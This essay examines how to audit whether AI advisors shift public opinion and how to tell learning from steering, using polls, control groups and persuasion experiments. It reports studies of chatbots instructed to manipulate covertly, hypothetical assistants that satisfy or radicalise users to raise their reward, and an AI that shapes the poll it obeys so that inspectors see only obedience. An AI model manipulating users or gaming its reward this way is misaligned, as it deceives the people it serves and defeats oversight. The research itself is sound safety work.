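# Detecting and auditing AI-driven drift in public opinion

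## What would an audit of AI influence on opinion have to show?

An audit of AI influence on public opinion is an attempt to establish whether an AI system that many people consult has changed what they think, and in what way. An advisor is any such system, whether a chatbot or another AI product that people turn to for information, judgement or help with writing, and an auditor is anyone who tries to establish its effect. Drift is a sustained change in the distribution of opinions in a population, whatever its cause.

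Suppose pollsters find that half of a country's public supports a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre. Two years later, 56% support it. In the meantime, half the population has started to consult the same AI advisor, often about traffic, taxes and the charge itself. A newspaper reports that AI has raised support for the charge by six points.

An audit would have to show that opinion changed, that the AI advisor caused the change, and that the change was steering and not learning. Learning is a change of opinion that follows from better evidence or reflection, and that the person would endorse if they knew how it came about. Steering is a change that follows the advisor's direction instead, whether or not anyone intended it. An auditor can have excellent evidence for any one of these three claims and none for the other two.

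### Change

"Opinion" can mean a person's attitude or their answer to a particular question on a particular day. The preprint *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the whole field as caught between a "latent set of beliefs" and the responses that imperfect instruments draw out. An auditor collects answers in order to learn about attitudes. If an AI advisor always calls a congestion charge a "clean air fee", its users may come to interpret a pollster's question about the charge differently, and their answers may change even though their attitude to paying it has not.

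The six-point rise may not reflect a real change even in how the population would answer, because pollsters question only a sample, which differs somewhat from the population by chance. This sampling error is usually measured by the margin of error, which *How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske, 2026) describes as the range within which the true answer likely falls. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p says yes, the margin at the customary 95% level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and an even split, that is about 3.1 points. *5 key things to know about the margin of error* (Pew Research Center, 2016) explains that the margin for a change between two polls is wider because both polls contribute error. For two polls of 1,000 people, it is about 4.4 points, so a six-point rise is probably more than chance. For two polls of 400, it is 6.9 points, so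 the same rise could be due to chance alone.

Sampling error is only the part of a survey's uncertainty that a simple formula can estimate. In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), Courtney Kennedy, Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric". A 2016 study of 4,221 late-campaign polls, summarised in Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error*, found a historical margin of 6 to 7 points, where pollsters usually state 3. The congestion-charge result would fall within that margin, but the figure describes the total error of election polls. An auditor who repeats one survey by the same method can avoid some of that error, because a constant bias cancels out when the auditor subtracts the first result from the second.

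A trend measured across surveys can be misleading if the method changes between them. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* reports a rise from a third of adults in 2024, but notes that the question had changed. In 2024, Pew asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026, it asked everybody, "Do you ever use" one? Taken literally, the new question is narrower, because someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up could answer yes to the old wording and no to the new. The growth is therefore probably real, but that conclusion depends on how the wording is interpreted. Different surveys can also disagree in the same year. AP-NORC (2026) found that 11% of Americans use chatbots daily, while Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey with a margin of error of 1.6 points,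 found 24%. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, which probably reflects differences in what the surveys asked or whom they reached.

A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly, which gives stronger evidence of change than comparing two separate samples. The Center for Communication and Civic Renewal (2026), at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, has run one since October 2024, with further interviews in 2025 and spring 2026. In the congestion-charge case, a panel could show whether a six-point rise in support came from ten people in a hundred coming to support the charge and four turning against it, or from six coming to support it and nobody else changing their mind. It would also help the auditor separate changes of mind from the slow replacement of older citizens by younger ones, but it would not establish why anyone's opinion changed.

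### Cause

A claim that the advisor caused the rise compares actual opinion with a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of what opinion would have been without the advisor, or with a different one. Nobody can observe this baseline directly. If support would have reached 55% anyway, because petrol became more expensive or a new tram line opened, the advisor added one point to the final 56%. If support would have fallen to 48%, the advisor added eight points. If it would have risen to 58%, the advisor lowered support by two points, even though the polls were rising.

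The observed change is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect and can even have the wrong sign. There may also be an effect when opinion doesn't change. If both polls had shown 50%, the advisor might still have prevented a fall to 45%, and an auditor who investigates causes only after seeing a shift would miss that effect.

Comparing people who use the advisor with people who do not is not enough to show the advisor's effect, because people choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who do are different to begin with. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of American adults under 50 use ChatGPT, against 28% of those aged 50 and over. Suppose half the population uses the advisor, and support for the charge rises from 50% to 60% among users and from 50% to 52% among non-users, for an average of 56%. Anything that made the charge more attractive to younger people would produce the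 same pattern as the eight-point gap between the groups, even if the advisor had no effect.

A control group, made up of people assigned not to receive the influence under study, deals with this. The auditor compares them with the people who were exposed. If the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including traits nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce suggests that the advisor had an effect. Two complications remain. Users talk to non-users, so the advisor may have indirectly caused some of the non-users' two points. Researchers call this spillover, and in this example it makes the comparison understate the total effect. "Without the advisor" is also ambiguous, because people deprived of one chatbot might turn to a search engine, another chatbot or a relative, and the advisor's effect is different relative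 to each. A study therefore has to define its estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, before its result can be interpreted.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), an audit from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, applies the same logic to a chatbot's answers. In the days before the midterms of 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races asked the same election questions through their own accounts. They asked each question four times, twice with the memory feature on, so that ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations, and twice with it off as a control. Two AI judges scored every answer for partisan slant from −3 to +3. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question and setting stay the same, so a difference between an answer with memory and one without proves little by itself. The researchers therefore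 compared that difference with the difference between two answers in the same setting. It was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The audit measured slant in ChatGPT's answers but did not measure whether those answers changed participants' opinions.

The follow-up shows that the advisor can change between audits. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports a repeat of the audit with 167 users about a week after the vote. ChatGPT now named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers to requests for voting advice, up from 2 of 576. The rise may be because the requests were now in the past tense ("Who should I have voted for") or because nothing was at stake any longer. Those explanations fit the change in sources less well. Before the election, 78% of the answers to such requests cited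 Democracy Works, the official voting-information source that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, and afterwards none did, which looks like a change in the product. An auditor of the congestion-charge case would face many such changes over two years and would have to say which version of the advisor caused which effects.

### Character

Even if a well-run experiment traces all six points to the advisor, it doesn't show whether the advisor manipulated its users. The advisor might have described accurately how such charges had worked elsewhere, including the costs to drivers, and users who later read the full record might have stood by their new view. Or it might have put the cleaner air first and left out the costs. The polls and the experimental result would be the same in both cases, because this kind of experiment measures only how far people's opinions moved. Definitions of manipulation differ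 on where to draw the line, but applying any of them requires facts that neither the poll nor the experiment supplies.

Users can also find the line hard to see. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT and came away feeling ready to vote. He also calls it "a people pleaser" that speaks well of whatever he leans towards. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such a system may leave users more confident without teaching them more about the world. Johnson may well have learned a great deal, but his satisfaction is not evidence of it, because he would probably feel much the same if ChatGPT had only repeated his own leanings.

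Evidence about character does not establish the other claims either. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races for Congress or governor. Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%. The researchers used the developer interface and a prompt that forbade hedging; the consumer apps declined to answer the same direct question. A lean that large is a reason to worry about steering, but it does not show that any voter's opinion changed. Two models leaning opposite ways could also each influence many people without changing the national average.

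A chatbot's answer can be harmful without steering opinion. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes a study of seven chatbots in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. A wrong registration deadline can keep people from voting while leaving their opinions unchanged.

Auditors have several kinds of test to draw on, and each bears mainly on one of the claims.

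| Test | Claim it bears on | What it could establish about the congestion charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated surveys and panels | Change | Whether support really rose, and who moved |
| Control groups | Cause | How much further people moved with the advisor than without it |
| Estimates of the counterfactual baseline | Cause | Where national support would have stood after two years |
| Comparison with informed opinion | Character | Whether 56% is nearer to what people think once they have balanced information |
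| Measures of opinion diversity | Change, and indirectly character | Whether views bunched together as the average rose |
| Tests of the advisor's answers | Character | Whether the answers favour one side of the question |
| Study of the model's internals | Character | Whether the model answers as it does because of the effect on opinion |

### How many people ask

The United States of 2026 already roughly resembles the imagined country, where nearly half the population has one advisor in common. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 49% use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT. They also found that 42% of adults search for information with chatbots and 13% get news from them. AI can also reach people without a chatbot, as 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results.

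Use for elections is smaller and harder to measure. For *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October. Eight per cent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, and 40% of that group, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. Other surveys give higher numbers. In May, caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reported that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, and CITP Blog cites a figure of 40% of adults from the civic organisation NCoC and the Carter Center. These surveys asked different groups of people and defined use differently. Pew's figure is the safest for deliberate use close to polling day, though it misses people who read an AI summary without looking for one.

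In a Yale study from October, 36% of participants asked a chatbot to help them choose a candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic newspaper report. The study covered about 2,500 people in 35 states, all of whom used chatbots at least weekly, so the figure does not extend to voters at large. Once participants had described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. Before the election, the Princeton researchers had found recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Princeton audit sent set questions, while the Yale participants held conversations. NPR saw the same pattern on a small scale when five chatbots all declined at first to recommend anyone, but all except Gemini produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts.

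AI influence on a small share of people can matter even when polls can't detect it. If chatbot advice moved one in ten of that 3% of adults to the same side, that side would gain about 0.3 points. That is enough to decide a very close race, but it is far inside the margin of error of any ordinary survey, so an auditor who relied on polls would miss it.

In the extreme case, a poll can make an AI's influence on opinion look like obedience to the public. Suppose a very capable AI runs some part of public life, its makers have required it to carry out whatever the public prefers, and it also answers the public's questions. At 50% support it leaves the congestion charge alone, and at 56% it introduces one. If its own answers caused the six-point rise, it has partly determined its own instructions without disobeying anyone. Inspectors who compare its conduct with the poll will find perfect obedience,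 because the poll is both the evidence of what people want and the command the AI carries out. This could happen without any plan on the AI's part, through an unnoticed bias in its answers. To find out whether the instruction was the public's own, the inspectors would have to establish the cause and character of the change in opinion, which would require a measure of opinion that the AI had not already influenced.

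## What separates learning from being steered?

Suppose a driver called Maria opposed the congestion charge in January, discussed it with the advisor for several months and supported it by June. Suppose also that an experiment showed the conversations changed her mind. Whether she learned something or the advisor steered her depends on facts about the conversations, Maria and perhaps the advisor's makers. Researchers disagree about which of these facts matter.

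The closest established concept to steering is manipulation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding in order to achieve a goal. The report contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It adds that researchers dispute how to separate the two in practice.

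Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys their attempts. Most accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, and all of them face counterexamples. Graphic smoking warnings can work on people's feelings without telling them anything new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Nagging involves no trick, but many people would call it manipulation. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will fit every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is enough to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem, and an auditor can do the same.

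### Whether the belief is true

The simplest criterion is accuracy. Maria has learned something if her beliefs have moved towards the truth. This suits questions with a known answer. If similar charges have cut traffic by about 20%, and Maria's estimate rose from 5% to 18%, she is now better informed.

But people can reach the truth for bad reasons. Suppose the advisor invented the study that convinced Maria, and its figure happened to be right. Her belief is now more accurate, but she would be dismayed to learn where it came from. She might also move away from the truth after reading an honest pilot study whose result was a fluke, even though she responded sensibly to the evidence and nobody steered her.

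True statements can also mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The wording of a fact can matter too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements are accurate, so a fact-checker would find no error in either.

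### Whether the belief fits the evidence

An auditor could instead ask whether Maria changed her mind by as much as the evidence warranted. The standard way to work this out is Bayesian updating, which treats a belief as a probability. The probability before the new evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it would be more likely to turn up if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes's rule is:

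P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Suppose Maria thinks it 50% likely that the charge would reduce traffic. She then hears of a pilot study with a favourable result, which would occur 80% of the time if such charges work and 20% of the time if they don't. Her estimate should rise to 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 80%. If the advisor describes the same pilot in five conversations and she mistakes it for five independent studies, the same calculation will raise her estimate to 99.9%, even though everything the advisor told her about the pilot was accurate. The auditor can attribute the rise from 50% to 80% to the evidence, and the rise from 80% to 99.9% to repetition.

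This criterion catches a good deal that accuracy misses, but not everything, because someone can choose the evidence a rational person responds to. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. She wants only to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full result honestly.

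He chooses an investigation that always flags a guilty defendant and also flags 3 in 7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation flags all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore exactly 50% likely to be guilty:

P(guilty given a flag) = 1 × 0.3 ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent. (At exactly 50% she could go either way, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. He could make her strictly prefer conviction by flagging very slightly fewer innocent people.)

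| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| One that reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The trick works because the judge's verdict depends only on whether her belief in a defendant's guilt reaches 50%. Bayes's rule requires only that her posteriors average out to her prior, and here they do, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The prosecutor lets her become certain that 40 defendants are innocent, which loses him no convictions because she would have acquitted them anyway. That allows him to raise her belief in the guilt of the other 60 to 50%, just enough to convict.

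The judge passes every test so far. Nobody has lied to her, and she has updated perfectly. Her beliefs have also become more accurate. The average squared gap between her probability of guilt and the truth (1 for guilty, 0 for innocent) falls from 0.21 to 0.15. Yet she gives no more correct verdicts than she would have without the investigation. Her mistakes are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones.

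People can be steered even when the evidence they see is true and they update on it rationally. The judge knew how the investigation worked and drew her own conclusion, but the number of convictions depended on which investigation the prosecutor chose. Another honest investigation would have produced 30 convictions. If steering means that opinion follows someone's direction instead of the balance of evidence, then that balance has to include what an impartial investigator would have looked for, as well as what reached the judge.

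An AI advisor could do the same to a population. Suppose every voter thinks the congestion charge is 30% likely to work and would support it if that rose to 50%. The advisor reports to each voter privately. It gives everyone a favourable report if the charge would work, and gives one to a random 3 in 7 voters if the charge would fail. In the second case, about 43% of voters end up supporting the charge, compared with none if they had never asked. Each voter has updated correctly. They could discover the truth by comparing reports, because under this rule an unfavourable report appears only when the charge would fail.

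Real users are in a worse position than the judge because they rarely know how an advisor selects what it tells them. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation flagged only 1 in 10 innocent defendants, a flag would raise her estimate of the probability of guilt to 81% instead of 50%. To decide whether Maria's change of mind fits the evidence, an auditor has to know both what the advisor told her and what it left out.

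### Whether the influence was open

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence". On their account, which Noggle's entry discusses at length, the target is not consciously aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. This view is attractive because people who know about an influence can take it into account when they make up their minds.

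It also suggests a test, which is to disclose the influence and see whether its effect lasts. Suppose Maria learns that the advisor called the charge a "clean air fee" because that name raises support. If her support then drops, some of it came from the name. Support based on sound evidence should drop less, because learning that someone showed her a study to persuade her may make her read it more carefully but doesn't change the results.

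The difficulty is that a lot of manipulation is open. People usually notice when someone nags them or tries to make them feel guilty, but it can still work. An advisor could remind Maria every week that decent people support the charge, and she might give in even though she saw what it was doing. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studies manipulation in conversations with AI, also treats the covert pursuit of an undisclosed objective as one mark of manipulation. But a teenager who nags a parent for a phone has no secret objective, and neither does Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor.

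It is also unclear how much someone must know for an influence to count as open. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developer trained it or even that it is running, and that not even designers fully understand how such systems behave. If Maria had to understand how the advisor produces its answers, nearly everything she learned from it would count as hidden influence, including the tram times. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define AI manipulation, treats covertness as a good but sometimes counterproductive proxy for manipulation. That seems right. If an effect disappears when the influence is disclosed, the auditor has reason to suspect steering, but an effect that survives disclosure may still result from pressure or selection.

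### What the influencer was after

Most people would judge the prosecutor partly by his aim, but an AI advisor's aim may be harder to judge. Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish an incentive from an intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Developers often train chatbots on human approval, which gives a chatbot an incentive to win approval by any means that works. This may be one reason language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. But an incentive means only that influence would have been rewarded in training. The system may never have learned to act on that incentive, and it may also influence people by accident.

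Intent is closer to what people ordinarily mean by manipulation. The same researchers ascribe intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, though there is no agreed way to measure this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever increases votes for a certain candidate. It could end up using techniques that anybody would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though nobody did and the algorithm has no human-like intentions. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intent. Others would deny that this is manipulation, call it manipulation in a looser sense, or blame careless designers.

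For public opinion, it makes sense to drop the requirement of intent. If an algorithm has pushed voters towards a candidate, they are in the same position whether or not the push was planned. Intent still matters when a developer tries to correct the problem, because a system that plans for an outcome, unlike one with an accidental lean, may find another route when the first is blocked.

Harm, another common element in definitions, is less useful here. To say whether Maria's new opinion harms her, an auditor would have to decide whether the congestion charge is good for her, which is what the public is arguing about. Influence can also be questionable even when it is beneficial. When countries change the organ donation form so that people are donors unless they opt out, many more register, partly through inertia. The EU's AI Act nevertheless prohibits manipulative techniques only where they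 cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind explain in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Such harm would be hard to establish for a six-point rise in support for a traffic charge.

### Questions of value

Maria could know exactly how the charge would affect traffic, air quality and household budgets and still have to decide whether cleaner air is worth the cost to commuters. Two people who agree on every fact can disagree about that. Even if moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers believe, an auditor has no agreed answer to judge a change of mind against. The auditor can therefore apply accuracy and Bayes's rule only to the factual part of her opinion.

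Endorsement is the obvious alternative, because it lets Maria judge the change herself. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues for it in recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what to show people online. People have preferences about their own preferences. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and so would benefit from a system that brought about that change. Someone with a guilty pleasure might not welcome a system that strengthened it.

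Ashton and Franklin add that people care about how their preferences change. They generally approve of changes that come from knowledge or experience they sought out, but not of changes that someone else makes without their permission. A system that could predict its effect on a user might therefore ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers.

This helps an auditor because it works for both facts and values and does not require anyone to rule on whether Maria's new opinion is correct. It also allows people to ask for influence. Someone who wants to become less hostile to cyclists can use an advisor for that without being a victim of it.

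However, people sometimes approve of manipulation and resent learning. Noggle's entry describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She may well be grateful to him, but it would still have been better if he had found an honest way to help. Someone else may regret reading the evidence that destroyed a comforting belief, even though they learned from it.

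A deeper problem is that the person's approval may itself be a result of the influence. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It soothes her worries, and Alice ends up happily eating fast food and endorsing what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by this when she made her original request.

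They also give a small mathematical model in which a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. Three exposures therefore total +100. A system that maximises the sum of these scores, each given by Bob as he is at that moment, will expose him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. No course of action is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob, because the original Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and the converted Bob wants it always to do so, even if he stops being one.

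Going by what people wanted before the influence began would hold them to whatever they happened to believe at the start. If Bob had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that serves a man's initial preferences and so encourages unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve, and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the AI should do nothing. The mathematics also doesn't settle whether the earlier or the later Bob is right. If the influence is instead schooling that someone resists as a child and is glad of as an adult, the later judgement seems better.

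Appealing to people's preferences about their own preferences does not solve the problem. Ashton and Franklin think these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a system could change them too and then satisfy them legitimately.

Approval is more convincing when a person gives it both before and after the change. If Maria says in January that she would be happy for the advisor to change her mind by showing her how charges have worked elsewhere, and in June reads a full account of what it did and still approves, an auditor has good grounds to call it learning. If she approves only in June, her approval alone can't settle whether she learned or was steered, and on a question of pure value there may be nothing else that can. This test also assumes that the advisor had not already influenced her by January. Once a whole population has used such an advisor for ten years,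 it may be hard to find anyone it hasn't already influenced.

### What an auditor could observe

| Criterion | Observation that bears on it | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Users' answers to factual questions before and after they consult the advisor | Questions with settled answers, from a source other than the advisor |
| Proportion to evidence | How far users move compared with people who get the same facts elsewhere, and what the advisor leaves out | Records of conversations and an independent survey of the evidence |
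| Openness | Whether the change shrinks when a random half of users learn what the advisor was doing | Someone who knows what it was doing |
| Incentive | Which reactions from users raised the system's reward in training | The developer's training records |
| Intent | Whether the system changes tactics to reach the same outcome when one stops working | Repeated tests, or access to the model's internals |
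| Endorsement | Whether users approve before the change, soon after it and after a period away from the advisor | People willing to answer at each stage, starting before exposure |

These observations can support different conclusions, as the Google DeepMind study shows. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either talking to Gemini 3 Pro or reading information cards. One version of the model was instructed to push participants covertly towards one side using manipulative techniques. Another had the same kind of covert goal but was not instructed to use those techniques and was told not to deceive participants. The cards also favoured one side.

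In the policy conversations, another AI model checked the answers for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of answers from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of answers from the other. Both versions changed more people's opinions on policy than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. Results varied elsewhere. On finance, for example, the more manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held.

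An auditor who counted manipulative cues would therefore have learned little about how far either version moved opinion on policy, and one who measured only opinion could not have distinguished the two. One version was far worse by the standard of manipulative technique, but both were steering people by the standard of hidden aims. Because the cards were also one-sided, the experiment measured what a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading, not how far people moved from the views they would have held with balanced information.

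*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests the openness criterion experimentally. It builds on earlier evidence that AI agents with hidden incentives can measurably change people's beliefs during everyday requests for advice, at least in the short term. The researchers adapted one of these manipulative agents and built an interface that discloses manipulation to the user, to test whether disclosure changes the effect on belief. A smaller effect would not be conclusive by itself, because a warning may make people distrust good evidence along with bad. An auditor using this method would also need to attach the same warning to balanced answers and check whether it reduced their effect just as much.

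## What can a control group show, and when does it fail?

Whether the advisor taught Maria something or steered her is a question only if it changed her mind, and nobody can tell whether it did by looking at Maria alone. Statisticians call the opinions she would hold in June with and without the advisor her potential outcomes. The advisor's effect on her is the difference between the two, but only one of them ever occurs.

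Researchers therefore work with averages. Write Y(1) for a person's opinion with the advisor and Y(0) for the same person's opinion without it. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the study. An auditor who simply compares users with non-users gets something else:

gap between the groups = [mean Y(1) of users − mean Y(0) of users] + [mean Y(0) of users − mean Y(0) of non-users]

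The left-hand bracket is the advisor's effect on its users, and the right-hand bracket is the difference between users and non-users that would have existed without it. In the earlier example, 60% of users and 52% of non-users supported the congestion charge. If 58% of the users would have supported it without the advisor, the eight-point gap consists of a two-point effect and a six-point difference between the kinds of people in each group. Randomly assigning who gets the advisor makes the right-hand bracket zero, apart from chance differences.

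### Which effect the lottery measures

Random assignment lets researchers measure the effect of what they assign, which in a study of conversations is not the conversation itself. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine researchers who want to know whether civil conversation improves people's view of democratic institutions. The researchers randomly assign each participant a chatbot instructed to be civil or uncivil. A 40-year-old therapist gets the uncivil chatbot and soon calms the exchange. A 22-year-old internet troll gets the same chatbot and insults it, and the exchange gets steadily worse. Both were in the uncivil group, but only the troll had an uncivil conversation, partly because of his own personality.

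Comparing the two groups still validly shows what happens when people receive one chatbot rather than the other. Fresh and Shin call this a policy effect, where a policy is the rule by which a system turns the conversation so far into its next message. The policy includes the system's instructions, training and settings. Answering other questions requires different random assignments.

| Estimand | Question about the congestion charge | What the auditor would have to randomise |
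| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy effect | Does support differ if people use this advisor rather than another? | Which system each person gets |
| Opening-message effect | Does it matter if the advisor begins by calling the charge a "clean air fee"? | The opening message |
| Message effect | Given everything said so far, would it matter if the advisor now mentioned the cost to commuters? | The next message, among people whose conversations have reached a similar point |
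| Feature effect | Does a warmer tone raise support? | Tone alone, with everything else in the messages unchanged |
| Dosage effect | Does a year of favourable descriptions do more than a week? | The amount of exposure |

The policy effect is the easiest to measure and the most useful for deciding whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't show what in the conversations changed people's opinions. Suppose the advisor mentions exemptions for disabled drivers only when a user asks whether the charge is fair, and users who hear about them become more supportive. The exemptions may have persuaded them, or people who ask about fairness may already have been readier to change their minds. Fresh and Shin show that this kind of bias arises whenever a user's character influences both what they say and their final opinion, and what they say influences the next message.

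Randomising the message itself would remove that bias but leave another. An advisor told to be warmer may also write longer answers, sound more expert and keep people talking, so an auditor could be wrong to credit warmth for any change in opinion. To isolate the effect of one feature, the auditor has to measure or hold constant everything else about the messages that affects opinion, which Fresh and Shin consider unlikely in practice.

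Even the policy effect depends on two assumptions that may not hold for a popular advisor. The first is that everyone in a group gets the same policy. If the advisor learns from early users which arguments work on sceptics, it will be more persuasive with later users, so there is no single policy whose effect can be measured. The second is that nobody's opinion depends on which group someone else is in, which is violated when friends talk to each other.

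### What one conversation does

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure a policy effect over a few minutes. The largest discussed here, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged over the versions tested, the AI moved agreement by 9.4 points. These points measure movement on the agreement scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides, so they aren't directly comparable with a six-point rise in a poll.

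Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same AI. Conversation was 41% more effective than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more effective with GPT-4.5, or roughly 10 points against 7 in both cases. This is good evidence that an AI people can talk to is more persuasive than a short written message. The back-and-forth may not explain the difference, though, because a nine-minute conversation can also hold more material than 200 words.

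The researchers also varied the AI's instructions at random. It was most persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence, moving agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. But with the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

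The falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people. In one group, the researchers told a model to use made-up information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of packing a conversation with claims. Still, people in these experiments changed their views substantially on evidence of very mixed quality. The size of the shift doesn't indicate which claims were true, so it is hard to tell from it whether the public is learning.

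*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, which is a better comparison than no conversation because it cancels out any effect of simply chatting with an AI. Relative to that group, randomly recruited members of the public moved agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3 after about eight hours of paid preparation. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

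Some of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but it still won. It lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write at a human pace, with about 50 words per message and a 92-second delay. The number of checkable claims in a conversation then fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The researchers conclude that the volume of information probably explains the AI's advantage, and other evidence in the study supports this. But participants also found the slower AI more human and less enjoyable to talk to, so the limit changed more than the number of claims. This is another case where randomly assigning policies gives only indirect evidence about a feature.

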